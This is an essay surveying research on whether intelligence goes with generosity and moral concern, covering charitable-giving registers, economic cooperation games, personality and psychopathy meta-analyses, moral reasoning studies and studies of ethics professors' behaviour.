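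In 2021, 62% of the world's adults said they had helped a stranger in the past month, and 35% said they had given to charity, according to *Demographic variation in charitable giving and helping across 22 countries*.

In research on social class, the link with helping depends on the kind of help. Stark and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between higher class and help that cost no money and involved no contact with the recipient, such as signing up as a volunteer. For help given face to face, the correlation was about 0.02, whether or not the help cost money. They think working-class people have less to give but depend on one another more, and so feel more obliged to help someone in front of them. If intelligence follows the same pattern, the Swedish study measured the kinds of generosity most strongly linked to it.

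There is some evidence that intelligent people give and help more. In *Learning to give*, the genes that favour education predicted blood donation, charitable giving and volunteering, but had no clear link with informal help. Taylor and Lachman (2025), in *Prosociality, Cognition, & Health*, studied 2,096 Americans aged 42 to 92 and adjusted for age, sex, race, education and income. They found that people who helped others informally, like volunteers and donors, had better memory and reasoning than those who didn't. But they measured helping and mental ability at the same time, and at those ages the causes could run either way. Helping others may keep the mind active, and people whose minds are failing often need help themselves.

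Volunteering takes time rather than money, so it helps test whether intelligent people give more simply because they have more to spend. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a 2014 study by Aranda and Siyaranamual, in which people with better mathematical and verbal skills did more voluntary, charitable and political work. *Predictors of engaging in voluntary work during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 31,890 adults in the UK and measures education rather than intelligence. People with degrees had about twice the odds of taking part in formal volunteering and in what the researchers call social action. Education also predicted neighbourhood volunteering, while income predicted only social action.

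Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of intelligence and prosocial behaviour like the one on class, so it is hard to know how many studies found no link and were never published.

### Generous acts and generous motives

Records of giving and helping show only what people did, and a generous act does not prove a generous motive. A pension swindler might donate to the local hospital every Christmas so that widowers will see his name on the donors' board and trust him.

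Elinder and Erixson list several theories of why intelligence might increase giving, and only some involve kindness. Peter Singer's theory is that the ability to reason about ethics came with high intelligence. Another is that clever people understand others' needs better. The other theories would apply equally to selfish people. Clever people can more easily replace what they give away. A gift can show that the giver has plenty to spare. And clever people may see more clearly that favours tend to be returned.

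In the Swedish results, clever people gave more. This does count against one cynical theory Petrova describes, that people are generous by mistake because they miscalculate how much they will lose. If that were so, clever people should make the mistake less often and give less.

Of the three acts, voting had the strongest link with intelligence but is the weakest evidence of kindness. People vote out of habit, duty or interest in politics, and often for the party that will cut their own taxes. *Big Five personality traits and voting*, a review of personality research, reports that agreeable people are somewhat more likely to plan to vote. But low neuroticism, a tendency not to worry, stands out as the predictor of actually voting. Buying the car is also ambiguous evidence, since the buyer may want cheaper fuel or the latest technology.

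Giving is better evidence, and the tax reduction doesn't seem to have been the main motive. Donors had to give at least 2,000 kronor in a year to qualify, but gifts didn't cluster at that amount. They clustered at 200, 1,000, and 2,400 kronor, which is 200 a month.

Clever people may also be better at carrying out good intentions that others share. In another of the studies Elinder describes, Swedes with higher test scores got vaccinated against COVID-19 sooner and in greater numbers, even when compared with their twin brothers. Vaccination protects other people as well as oneself, but the effort of arranging it probably explains the gap better than concern for others does. The gap almost disappeared where people received a pre-booked appointment, so most of those who had lagged behind must have been willing to be vaccinated, or at least not strongly opposed. Registering as a donor and finding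 out when a European election is also take some effort. A fair test would offer everyone an equally easy way to give, and nobody appears to have run one with intelligence scores.

Elinder and Erixson also had survey answers from 581 of the men, who rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic on average. An agreement with the respondents prevented the researchers from linking these answers to the registers, so nobody knows whether the men who called themselves altruistic gave more.

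The Global Preference Survey (2018), by Armin Falk and colleagues, asked similar questions of about 80,000 people in 76 countries but did not test their intelligence. Instead, people rated their own skill at mathematics, and a rating one SD higher was associated with only 0.04 SD more altruism. Elinder and Erixson suggest that the link was weaker because the rating is a poor measure of intelligence. They had asked their Swedish respondents the same question, and the correlation between the answers and scores on the military test was only 0.40.

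Another possible problem is that some people may give themselves high marks for everything, including kindness. If the mathematics rating were related to altruism only because it partly reflects intelligence, its link with altruism in their Swedish data should have been about 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06. It was 0.11. Generous self-rating could explain the difference, but with so few men, it could also be chance.

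Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, gave 518 Chinese undergraduates Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out which piece completes a pattern. Students who scored higher reported more prosocial behaviour. Differences in empathy and in how important being moral was to students' sense of self, both measured by questionnaire, could statistically account for the link. That fits the idea that intelligence strengthens moral motivation. But every measure except the intelligence test was self-reported, and a student who wants to seem caring can claim to be empathetic, moral and helpful.

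Self-reports affect the results of research on class. In the supplement to the class meta-analysis, the correlation between class and prosocial behaviour was 0.10 when people described their own behaviour or someone else described it. When researchers observed the behaviour, the correlation was 0.02 and could have been due to chance. Part of that gap may be due to the kinds of behaviour researchers can observe, which include many laboratory tasks. The Swedish registers avoid the problem of self-report, but they can't show why anyone gave.

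People who make unusually large sacrifices might reveal more about motives than people who give $20. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on children who become vegetarian, summarises some of the research on them. People who pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities score higher than the general public on open-minded thinking and enjoyment of hard thinking, though neither trait is the same as intelligence. These donors, like people who give a kidney to a stranger, are also unusually good at recognising fear in faces.

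Data on anonymous gifts would help separate concern for others from concern for reputation. Wu and colleagues found that the correlation between social class and prosociality fell from 0.065 in public to 0.016 in private, so the better off may be more generous partly because others are watching. No comparable figure exists for intelligence, and the Swedish registers exclude anonymous gifts by design. The closest substitute is a laboratory game in which people divide money with a stranger they will never meet. Some researchers have found that intelligent people give more in this game, and others have found that they give less.

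## Whether intelligent people cooperate more

A tax register rarely shows whether a gift to charity also benefited the giver. In a laboratory game, researchers set the cost of each choice and decide whether the players will meet again, so they can separate strategic cooperation from unselfish cooperation, which otherwise look the same. People cooperate strategically when they expect to gain from it later, and unselfishly when they would do it anyway, even though they lose by it. A swindler who pays his early customers on time is cooperating strategically. Intelligence could make strategic cooperation more common without making anyone kinder.

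### Three games and the effect of repetition

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. A purely selfish player gives nothing.

In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund. The researchers increase the fund and then divide it equally among the members. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns most by contributing nothing while the others pay.

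In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If they play only once, a selfish player defects. Now suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating expects to earn 3/(1 − δ) in total. One who defects at once earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

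3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With a 75% chance of another round, the game lasts four rounds on average, and cooperating earns 12 while defecting earns 8. With a 25% chance, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3.

This calculation doesn't depend on concern for the other player. A purely selfish player who understands it and expects the partner to play this way will cooperate. But if each player expects the other to defect, both do best by defecting, however likely another round is.

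### Groups sorted by intelligence

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Garett Jones, 2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities since 1959. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average score in the SAT, an admissions test. Universities with high scores also differ in many other ways, including how rich their students are, so this comparison is only suggestive.

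Omar Al-Ubaydli, Jones and a colleague later tested individuals over ten rounds. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* reports that a player's own ability did not predict how often they cooperated, but that pairs with a higher average ability cooperated more.

The most informative experiments are in Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos's *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). British students took Raven's matrices and came back two days later to play for money. Without telling them, the researchers had put the high scorers in some sessions and the low scorers in others. For 45 minutes the students played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new anonymous partner. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the game would continue. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected,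 that player earned 50 and the other earned 12.

The two groups behaved alike in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers and stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

Much of the gap arose because low scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points at once but usually lost them far more when the partner retaliated. Proto and colleagues compare this mistake to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it when it matters. High scorers were no more forgiving than low scorers. Players in both groups nearly always defected after a partner did, and high scorers did so slightly more often, if anything.

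If intelligence made people generally more cooperative, high scorers should cooperate more in other games too. The researchers tested this with three other games and with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that had only a 50% chance of another round.

| Game | Mutually beneficial arrangement | Immediate result of breaking it | Gap between high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of another round | Both cooperate, for 48 points each | Gain of 2 | Large |
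| Prisoner's dilemma, 50% chance | The same | Gain of 2 | No clear gap |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Both compromise, for 48 each | Gain of 4 | Clear |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag, for 48 each | Loss of 23 | None |
| Battle of the sexes | Take turns at earning 48 and 25 | Loss of the whole round's points | Almost none, though high scorers learned to take turns faster |

Intelligence mattered when a small immediate gain conflicted with a larger later one. Keeping to the arrangement took little foresight when breaking it brought an immediate loss, and low scorers then did as well as high scorers.

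The shorter prisoner's dilemma needs a separate explanation, because with these payoffs selfish players can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. The difficulty is the risk of meeting a defector. With a 75% chance of another round, a player who cooperates until the partner defects earns more than one who always defects if at least 16% of the other players use the same strategy. With a 50% chance, the figure is 38%. The high scorers cooperated when they could expect to gain from it, but when the games were short and cooperating was riskier, cooperation failed to take off in all but one of their sessions.

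Two further results count against greater kindness as the explanation. High and low scorers agreed afterwards to about the same extent that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, also had a different effect from intelligence. The more intelligent groups learned to cooperate as they played. When the researchers sorted people by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10% more in their opening moves, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end.

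In *Who cooperates in repeated games* (2014), Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand measured kindness with a game instead of a questionnaire. People who gave more in a dictator game also cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only when selfish players could not profit from cooperating. The high scorers' cooperation rates of 80% to 90% came from games where cooperation was profitable, so they are very weak evidence that the high scorers cared about their partners.

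In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose in both groups, and low scorers earned about 3.5 points more per round than in sessions of their own. The high scorers did not use their advantage to exploit the low scorers. They may have taught them to cooperate, since a player who reliably punishes defection gives others a reason to stop defecting.

### Good plans and careless play

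*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) repeated a later experiment by the same team with enough participants to be almost certain of detecting effects of the original size. It replicated all the original findings. Intelligence did not predict whether people cooperated in the first round of a game. More intelligent players were more likely to follow a conditional strategy, such as copying the partner's last move, and made fewer errors in carrying it out.

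In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) prevented such errors by having a computer play for the students. Before each game, the 394 students chose one of ten complete strategies for the computer to follow. Students who scored higher on a matrix test cooperated no more than others, though they did reason further ahead about what other players would choose. So intelligence seems to increase cooperation largely by helping people stick to a plan from round to round, and much less by making them want a cooperative plan.

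That is a modest form of instrumental rationality. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) tested a related form directly. In the study, 256 people each made 25 choices about dividing points between two accounts, knowing that a coin toss would decide which account paid out. Some people chose as if they were pursuing a single aim, while others made choices that contradicted each other. The researchers grouped people by consistency and had them play 30 repeated prisoner's dilemmas within their group. By the later games, the most consistent quarter cooperated nearly 80% of the time and everyone else about 50%.

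Consistent people made fewer careless slips, such as defecting when their own strategy required cooperation. More intelligent people were less likely to lose track of what their partner's last move implied for the next one. Neither trait predicted whether someone cooperated in the first round, before there was anything to learn from. Agreeableness didn't either, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding that agreeable people start out more cooperatively.

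Knowing more about a partner can also reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability. In one version of the battle of the sexes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, and coordination broke down.

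Cooperation is also harder in large groups, because a member can punish one free rider only by withholding money from everyone. Mekvabishvili (2026), in *Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, found that more intelligent people contributed less over 20 rounds of a public goods game and expected lower contributions from others. The pattern disappeared when some players started with more money than others.

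### When kindness cannot pay

Anonymous games that people play only once are a better test of kindness, because nobody can repay a generous player or punish a selfish one. Elinder and Erixson count four earlier laboratory studies that found a negative link between intelligence and giving, two that found none and three that found a positive one. This count is uncertain. One of the three positive studies, by Guo and colleagues, relied on questionnaires. Elinder and Erixson also count the dictator games of Hermann Brandstätter and Werner Güth (2002) as showing no link, but Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, read them as showing a negative one.

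Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, report the most striking negative result. They paid 68 students at the London School of Economics to play the game once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Of those who scored at or below the median on an intelligence test, 53% cooperated, compared with 37% of those who scored above it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. An analysis using each student's exact score narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

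The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the less intelligent students were kinder. Half the students made their decisions in front of a video of a man who was playing the same game and sometimes looked into the camera. The video greatly increased cooperation among lower scorers and had no effect among higher scorers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Kanazawa and Fontaine argue that the human brain evolved where exchange was rarely anonymous, and that less intelligent people are more likely to act as if someone will find out what they did. If they are right, some of the lower scorers cooperated out of misplaced concern for their reputation, and the higher scorers defected because they understood the rules.

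Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman (2004), in *Share and Share Alike*, gave people $10 to divide in a dictator game. Higher scores on a cognitive test went with smaller gifts, particularly among women. Misunderstanding about the future can't easily explain this, because a dictator makes only one simple decision.

The positive results are no more decisive. Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2012) found in *Too smart to be selfish* that students with higher scores on the SAT mathematics section gave more in a dictator game, but students with better university grades gave less. Both groups were more generous in a set of smaller decisions about sharing money. The SAT result is more relevant because grades depend on diligence as well as intelligence, but a researcher who had recorded only grades and the dictator game would have found the opposite.

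Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte argue in *Altruistic behavior as a costly signal of general intelligence* (2007) that generosity can advertise intelligence. In their public goods game, people who contributed more than their share were more intelligent than those who contributed exactly their share or less. Kanazawa and Fontaine point out, however, that the group received a benefit only if contributions reached a target, and that before playing, each participant watched others miss it twice, with 95% and then 98% of what they needed. A selfish person who wanted the benefit might well have added a little extra. Those who gave exactly their share were also, if anything, slightly less intelligent than those who gave less, so generosity did not rise steadily with intelligence.

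Small samples alone could produce much of this disagreement. If the true correlation between intelligence and generosity were 0.1, about one in five studies with 68 participants would find a negative correlation, and only about one in eight would find a statistically significant positive one. Nobody seems to have pooled results from one-shot games as Jones did for repeated ones. The evidence so far is compatible with a weak link in either direction, but a strong link should have shown up more consistently.

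### Long-run interest or concern for others

The simplest reading of these experiments is that intelligence helps people pursue their long-run interests without changing how much they care about others. This explains why high scorers cooperated more only when cooperating meant giving up a small gain now for a larger one later, and why their opening moves were no kinder. It also fits a study of Chinese schoolchildren that Kanazawa and Fontaine describe. The more intelligent children were no more generous than their classmates in the dictator game, the public goods game or the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. They were more generous only in a version of the ultimatum game where the players later swapped roles.

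In *In Search of Homo economicus* (2014), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that 31 of 446 residents of well-off Tokyo suburbs kept all the money for themselves in every economic game. These 31 had high IQs and tended to deliberate before deciding. Another 39 people were nearly as selfish but acted on impulse. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* adds that the calculating group might behave selfishly only when they expected no later consequences, since they were also good at long-term planning. The 31 show that high intelligence and very little generosity can go together, but they reveal much less about the typical intelligent person, because more than nine in ten of the residents behaved differently.

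Research on how people make decisions suggests the same conclusion. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2018) cites a meta-analysis in which deliberation reduced cooperation that could not benefit the cooperator, but did not reduce strategic cooperation, which could. However, thinking longer about a decision is different from being intelligent, and an intelligent person may quickly reach either a selfish or a generous decision.

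*To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2015) reports two studies of the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an answer that comes to mind too easily, sent more money but did not return more. This is close to what the reading predicts, because sending money can be a good investment, while returning it to a stranger is only a cost.

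In a study by Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009), about 1,000 trainee truck drivers played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved after seeing what the other had done. The more intelligent drivers sent more money when they moved first, although Kanazawa and Fontaine note that this link became unclear once the researchers took account of willingness to take risks. When they moved second, the more intelligent drivers sent back more than the less intelligent ones if the other player had been generous, and less if the other player had been mean. Self-interest explains this less well, because a purely selfish player would have sent back nothing in either case. The more intelligent drivers gave up money to repay a stranger who could do nothing more for them, so they seem to have cared more about reciprocity, though not necessarily about other people's welfare in general.

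Another exception is help that costs little. *The cognitive basis of social behavior* (2015), by Brice Corgnet, Antonio Espín and Roberto Hernán-González, reports two studies of simple choices about money for oneself and another person. More reflective people more often chose to raise the other person's payment when doing so cost them little or nothing. Less reflective people were more likely to insist on equal amounts, or to make spiteful choices that kept the other person's payment down. When generosity was expensive, more reflective people were no more generous than others, and in one of the studies they were less likely to make the most generous choices. General intelligence did not explain these links, so they may reflect a thinking style rather than intelligence itself.

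If intelligent people share this willingness to help when helping requires little of them, the laboratory results are easier to reconcile with the Swedish registers, where one small gift was enough to count as giving.

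## Understanding other people and caring about them

Behaviour alone rarely separates moral competence from moral motivation, so psychologists have also measured each more directly. They test competence by looking at how accurately people read others and how they reason about right and wrong, and they measure motivation by using questionnaires and interviews to find out how much people care. Intelligent people do somewhat better on several of the competence tests, but they mostly score about the same as everyone else on the measures of caring.

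### Reading faces and voices

In a typical test of interpersonal sensitivity, people watch a short silent film of a stranger, or hear a voice with the words blurred, and choose the emotion or situation that fits. Nora Murphy and Judith Hall (2011), in *Intelligence and Interpersonal Sensitivity*, pooled 38 samples with 2,988 people and found that accuracy correlated with general intelligence at 0.19. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people reads others better about 56% of the time.

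Part of this link may come from the test format, since choosing between "contempt" and "disgust" takes vocabulary. But many of these tests are short and unreliable, which would make a real link look weaker than it is. Either way, the result supports only the competence claim, because people can use the skill to cheat others as well as to help them.

### Reasoning about dilemmas

Albert Wiggam wrote in 1941 that science had shown that more intelligent people tend to have better moral character. According to *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, he relied on unnamed tests of character. Later researchers mostly measured moral reasoning instead. Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife, then scored only the reasons they gave for their answers. Fear of prison counted as an early stage of moral development,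 and an appeal to a general principle as a late one. In the Defining Issues Test, a multiple-choice version, people rank a list of considerations by importance.

Gifted teenagers tend to do well on these tests. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, cite a 2005 study in which intelligence predicted the scores of both gifted teenagers and others. But they doubt that much of this research shows what it seems to. Many researchers compared pupils in gifted programmes with other pupils without measuring anyone's intelligence. Teachers usually choose pupils for these programmes, and family background and diligence influence their choice. Some critics also argue that the Defining Issues Test measures little beyond verbal ability. If so, the research shows only that one verbal test predicts another.

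Some research does not fit this pattern. According to the historical review, Kirsi Tirri (2011) concluded from work on gifted pupils in Finland, including science olympiad competitors, that high intellectual ability does not predict mature moral judgement.

Intelligence also seems to have little influence on people's moral judgments. In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by killing one, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway tram. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind*, report three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to accepting the sacrifice. This counts against the idea that clever people converge on one moral theory, but it doesn't test moral knowledge, because philosophers disagree about the right answer.

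### Children who know the rule

Beißert and Hasselhorn wanted a test that was closer to everyday life and covered feelings as well as reasons. They interviewed 129 German children aged six to eight, about half from programmes for the gifted, and gave them an intelligence test using shapes and patterns. Each child heard four stories, in which someone steals sweets, hides another child's things, picks on someone or refuses to share. The interviewers asked whether the act was all right and why. Then they asked how the child would feel after doing the same thing, and why.

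Children got two points for moral motivation if they would feel bad for a moral reason, such as the victim's sadness. They got one point if they would feel bad for another reason, such as fear of the teacher, and none if they would feel good.

Some children at this age already knew a rule without caring about it. All 129 said that all four acts were wrong, yet about one in eight said they would feel rather good or very good after stealing the sweets, and about one in four said so about hiding someone's things.

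Intelligence predicted neither the children's reasons nor their feelings. Its correlation with the total score for moral motivation was 0.04, and its correlations with the use of moral reasons in each story ranged from -0.12 to 0.10. With only 125 complete scores, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2, so it rules out only a strong link. Few of the children scored below average, and a verbal test might have predicted their reasons better than the shape-based test did.

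### Agreeableness, compassion and honesty

Personality questionnaires provide much larger samples. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled results from 329,621 people and found that agreeableness correlated with general mental ability at -0.01. The chance that the smarter of two random people is also the more agreeable is then

1/2 + arcsin(-0.01)/π ≈ 0.497

or 49.7%, very slightly worse than tossing a coin.

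Agreeableness covers manners as well as concern for others, so a surgeon who cares deeply about patients may still score low for arguing with colleagues. Compassion, one part of agreeableness, is closer to kindness. Its correlation with intelligence is much higher, at 0.21 across 357,568 people, but all except 3,021 of them came from a single survey, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960. When the researchers left that survey out, in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation fell to -0.01.

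| Trait | People | Correlation with general mental ability |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 329,621 | -0.01 |
| Compassion, with Project Talent | 357,568 | 0.21 |
| Compassion, without Project Talent | 3,021 | -0.01 |
| Politeness | 7,747 | 0.00 |
| Cooperation | 9,513 | 0.00 |
| Lack of aggression | 23,318 | 0.00 |
| Not manipulating others | 14,658 | -0.01 |
| Modesty | 18,561 | -0.10 |

The other evidence still matters, even though the survey had over 350,000 students. The survey also raised the correlation between intelligence and industriousness from 0.10 to 0.27, and the one between intelligence and orderly habits from -0.02 to 0.13. It made clever people look much more even-tempered too. So the clever students of 1960 gave more flattering answers about themselves on several unrelated subjects. They may really have been better in all these ways, but they may also have been quicker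 to see which answers looked good.

The 16 other samples are small. Stanek and Ones have better evidence from tests of fluid ability, the skill of solving unfamiliar problems. Across 41,967 people, fluid ability correlated with compassion at -0.05, so the true correlation between intelligence and compassion is probably close to zero. Even if it were 0.21, the smarter of two people would be the more compassionate only 57% of the time.

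Some psychologists add a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to the usual five. People who score high on it are sincere and modest, and don't exploit others even when they could get away with it. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, cites earlier research that found the trait unrelated to cognitive ability. This agrees with the figures for manipulation in the table. The small negative figure for modesty may not be a moral failing, because people who accurately say they are cleverer than most get lower modesty scores.

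All these figures rely on people's descriptions of themselves. A perceptive person may notice more of the times they failed to help and rate themselves lower, which would hide a real link. Questionnaires can also show a link, as Guo and colleagues' did with Chinese students.

### Callous, impulsive and manipulative people

Other research looks at people who conspicuously lack concern for others. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) pooled the research and found that more psychopathic people tend to be very slightly less intelligent, with a correlation of -0.07. An earlier version of the analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, conduct problems*, found the same correlation in a sample of 27,094 people. With a correlation this weak, the smarter of two random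 people is the more psychopathic about 48% of the time. These results contradict Hervey Cleckley's 1941 description of psychopathy, which listed "good intelligence" among its features, and the brilliant psychopath that films have since made familiar.

Intelligence is related in different ways to the traits that make up psychopathy. More intelligent people scored lower on the affective traits, such as lack of remorse and empathy, which is some support for the motivation claim. But they scored higher on the interpersonal traits, which include superficial charm and lying. Researchers often add these two sets together as "Factor 1", where the opposite trends would partly cancel out.

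"Factor 2" covers impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. Michels found a small negative correlation between it and intelligence. It is weak evidence about concern for others, because poor self-control can get a warm-hearted person into trouble too, and because Factor 2 partly reflects a record of offending. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a somewhat stronger correlation, -0.13, for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on conduct, and one of -0.11 for conduct disorder, its counterpart in children. Intelligence therefore seems more closely related to bad behaviour than to psychopathy overall.

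Psychologists group psychopathy with narcissism and Machiavellianism, a cold readiness to manipulate people, as the "dark triad". *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two theories of how these traits relate to intelligence. The "evil genius" theory predicts that clever people have more of them, because intelligence makes exploiting people easier. The "compensatory" theory predicts that clever people have less of them, because people who can't succeed through intelligence turn to manipulation. The correlations fit neither theory, ranging from -0.05 to 0.03 across 48 samples and 10,313 people, none of them prisoners or psychiatric patients.

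Michels later analysed 143 studies, including research on prisoners, and reached the same conclusion. Clearer Thinking reports that those correlations range from -0.06 to 0.08. Results vary considerably between studies. In O'Boyle and colleagues' analysis, for example, Machiavellianism was associated with slightly higher intelligence among students (0.08) and slightly lower intelligence among other adults (-0.04).

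A clever manipulator might hide their manipulativeness on a questionnaire, since people can tell what a question about using others is meant to measure. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend asking people who know the participants instead. This objection applies less to the Psychopathy Checklist, the standard measure of psychopathy, because a trained assessor fills it in after interviewing the person and checking their records.

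Manipulators don't typically seem to have unusual insight into other people either, though some may. O'Boyle and colleagues cite a review that found Machiavellianism unrelated to emotional intelligence or to skill at working out what others are thinking.

### How strongly clever people endorse moral values

Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, report the least flattering result for intelligent people. They used a theory that traces moral judgements to six intuitive "foundations": care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, explains that they considered four possibilities. Intelligence might have no link with the foundations, strengthen them all, weaken them all,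 or strengthen care and equality, which protect individuals, while weakening the others, which hold groups together.

In the first study, 463 people in the UK filled in a questionnaire about the moral foundations and took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 other people did both in one session, after Zakharin and Bates had registered their hypotheses. In both studies, people with higher ability endorsed all six foundations, including care, less strongly. The links were modest and about the same for men and women.

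People filling in the questionnaire rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions. One statement about care, for example, is that compassion is one of the most important virtues. The score measures how strongly someone professes a value, not how they treat people. A doctor who has spent years in refugee camps might give a lukewarm answer about compassion because she thinks competence saves more lives. Other foundations can even lead people to do harm. For instance, someone who values authority highly may be easier to recruit for a massacre.

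The way people answer questionnaires may also explain part of the result. Some people agree with almost any statement, and this habit is more common among people who do badly on cognitive tests. Because agreeing raises the score for every foundation, the habit alone would make less intelligent people seem to hold all six values more strongly, which is the pattern Zakharin and Bates found. More intelligent people would add to this pattern if caution led them to avoid the ends of the scale.

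Even with these doubts, the result doesn't support the claim that thinking better makes people care more. If that claim were true, care should have been the exception among the six. The result also conflicts with the Swedish survey by Elinder and Erixson, in which men with higher test scores rated themselves slightly more altruistic. Self-reports of caring evidently depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

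### Whether ethics professors behave better

If knowing more about right and wrong makes people better, ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues. There is no obvious reason to think they are more intelligent than other professors, so comparing the two groups tests the effect of moral knowledge, or at least of moral reflection. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *New Draft Essay*, noted that most philosophers he talked to seemed untroubled by the idea that ethicists behave no better. He thought it should trouble them, because people who give their careers to ethics should at least be more inclined than average to think morality important, and quicker to notice when someone breaks their favourite principles.

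He and Joshua Rust spent years collecting evidence. They searched library catalogues for missing books, counted the cups left behind in conference rooms, and sent professors e-mails that seemed to come from students. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring together 18 measures, including these:

| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
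| Borrowed philosophy books missing or over a year late | 8.5% | 5.7% | |
| Answered a student's e-mail | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Paid the conference fee | 74% | 76% | |
| Left a cup behind after a talk | 17% | 18% | |
| Out of touch with their mother for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009 | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Ate a mammal's meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
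| Gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

The last four rows come from professors' own answers in a 2009 survey, which are less reliable than direct measures. According to BioEdge, professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' e-mails answered only 64% of those that Schwitzgebel and Rust sent. The large gap in charitable giving is also doubtful. The researchers promised half the professors that they would give $10 to charity for a completed survey, and only the philosophers, supposedly the less generous group, replied more often when offered this incentive.

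Even the direct measures are imperfect, since some of the people who lost ethics books were presumably students, and not everyone in the audience at an ethics talk is an ethicist. But they show little difference overall. Across all the observations, Schwitzgebel and Rust counted a breach of some norm in 20.8% of cases for ethicists and 21.1% for other philosophers. The margin of error for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. Among passers-by questioned at a philosophy conference, 35% thought ethicists behaved better than other philosophers, 46% about the same, and 19% worse.

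Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see these results as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has much power over moral opinion and behaviour. It is less clear that the results show moral knowledge has no effect. Every professor knows that people should return library books and answer students, so ethicists may have no extra knowledge to act on in these matters. Much of their expertise lies in theories and arguments, and they disagree about which theory is true. Some may also have taken up ethics because they found it hard to be good. If they started out worse than their colleagues, years of reflection could have brought them up to average.

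The behaviours studied are also mostly small and easy to count. Schwitzgebel and Rust admit they never checked whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or better resist a false ideology.

Eating meat is a better test, because the ethicists' opinions on it differed from those of the other groups. In the survey, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet their last evening meal included meat about as often as the other philosophers' did, and only eight percentage points less often than the other professors'. The ethicists did slightly better on a second question, with 27% saying they ate no mammal meat in a typical week, against 20% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors. Across all the issues, ethicists were no more likely than the others to act in line with their stated opinions.

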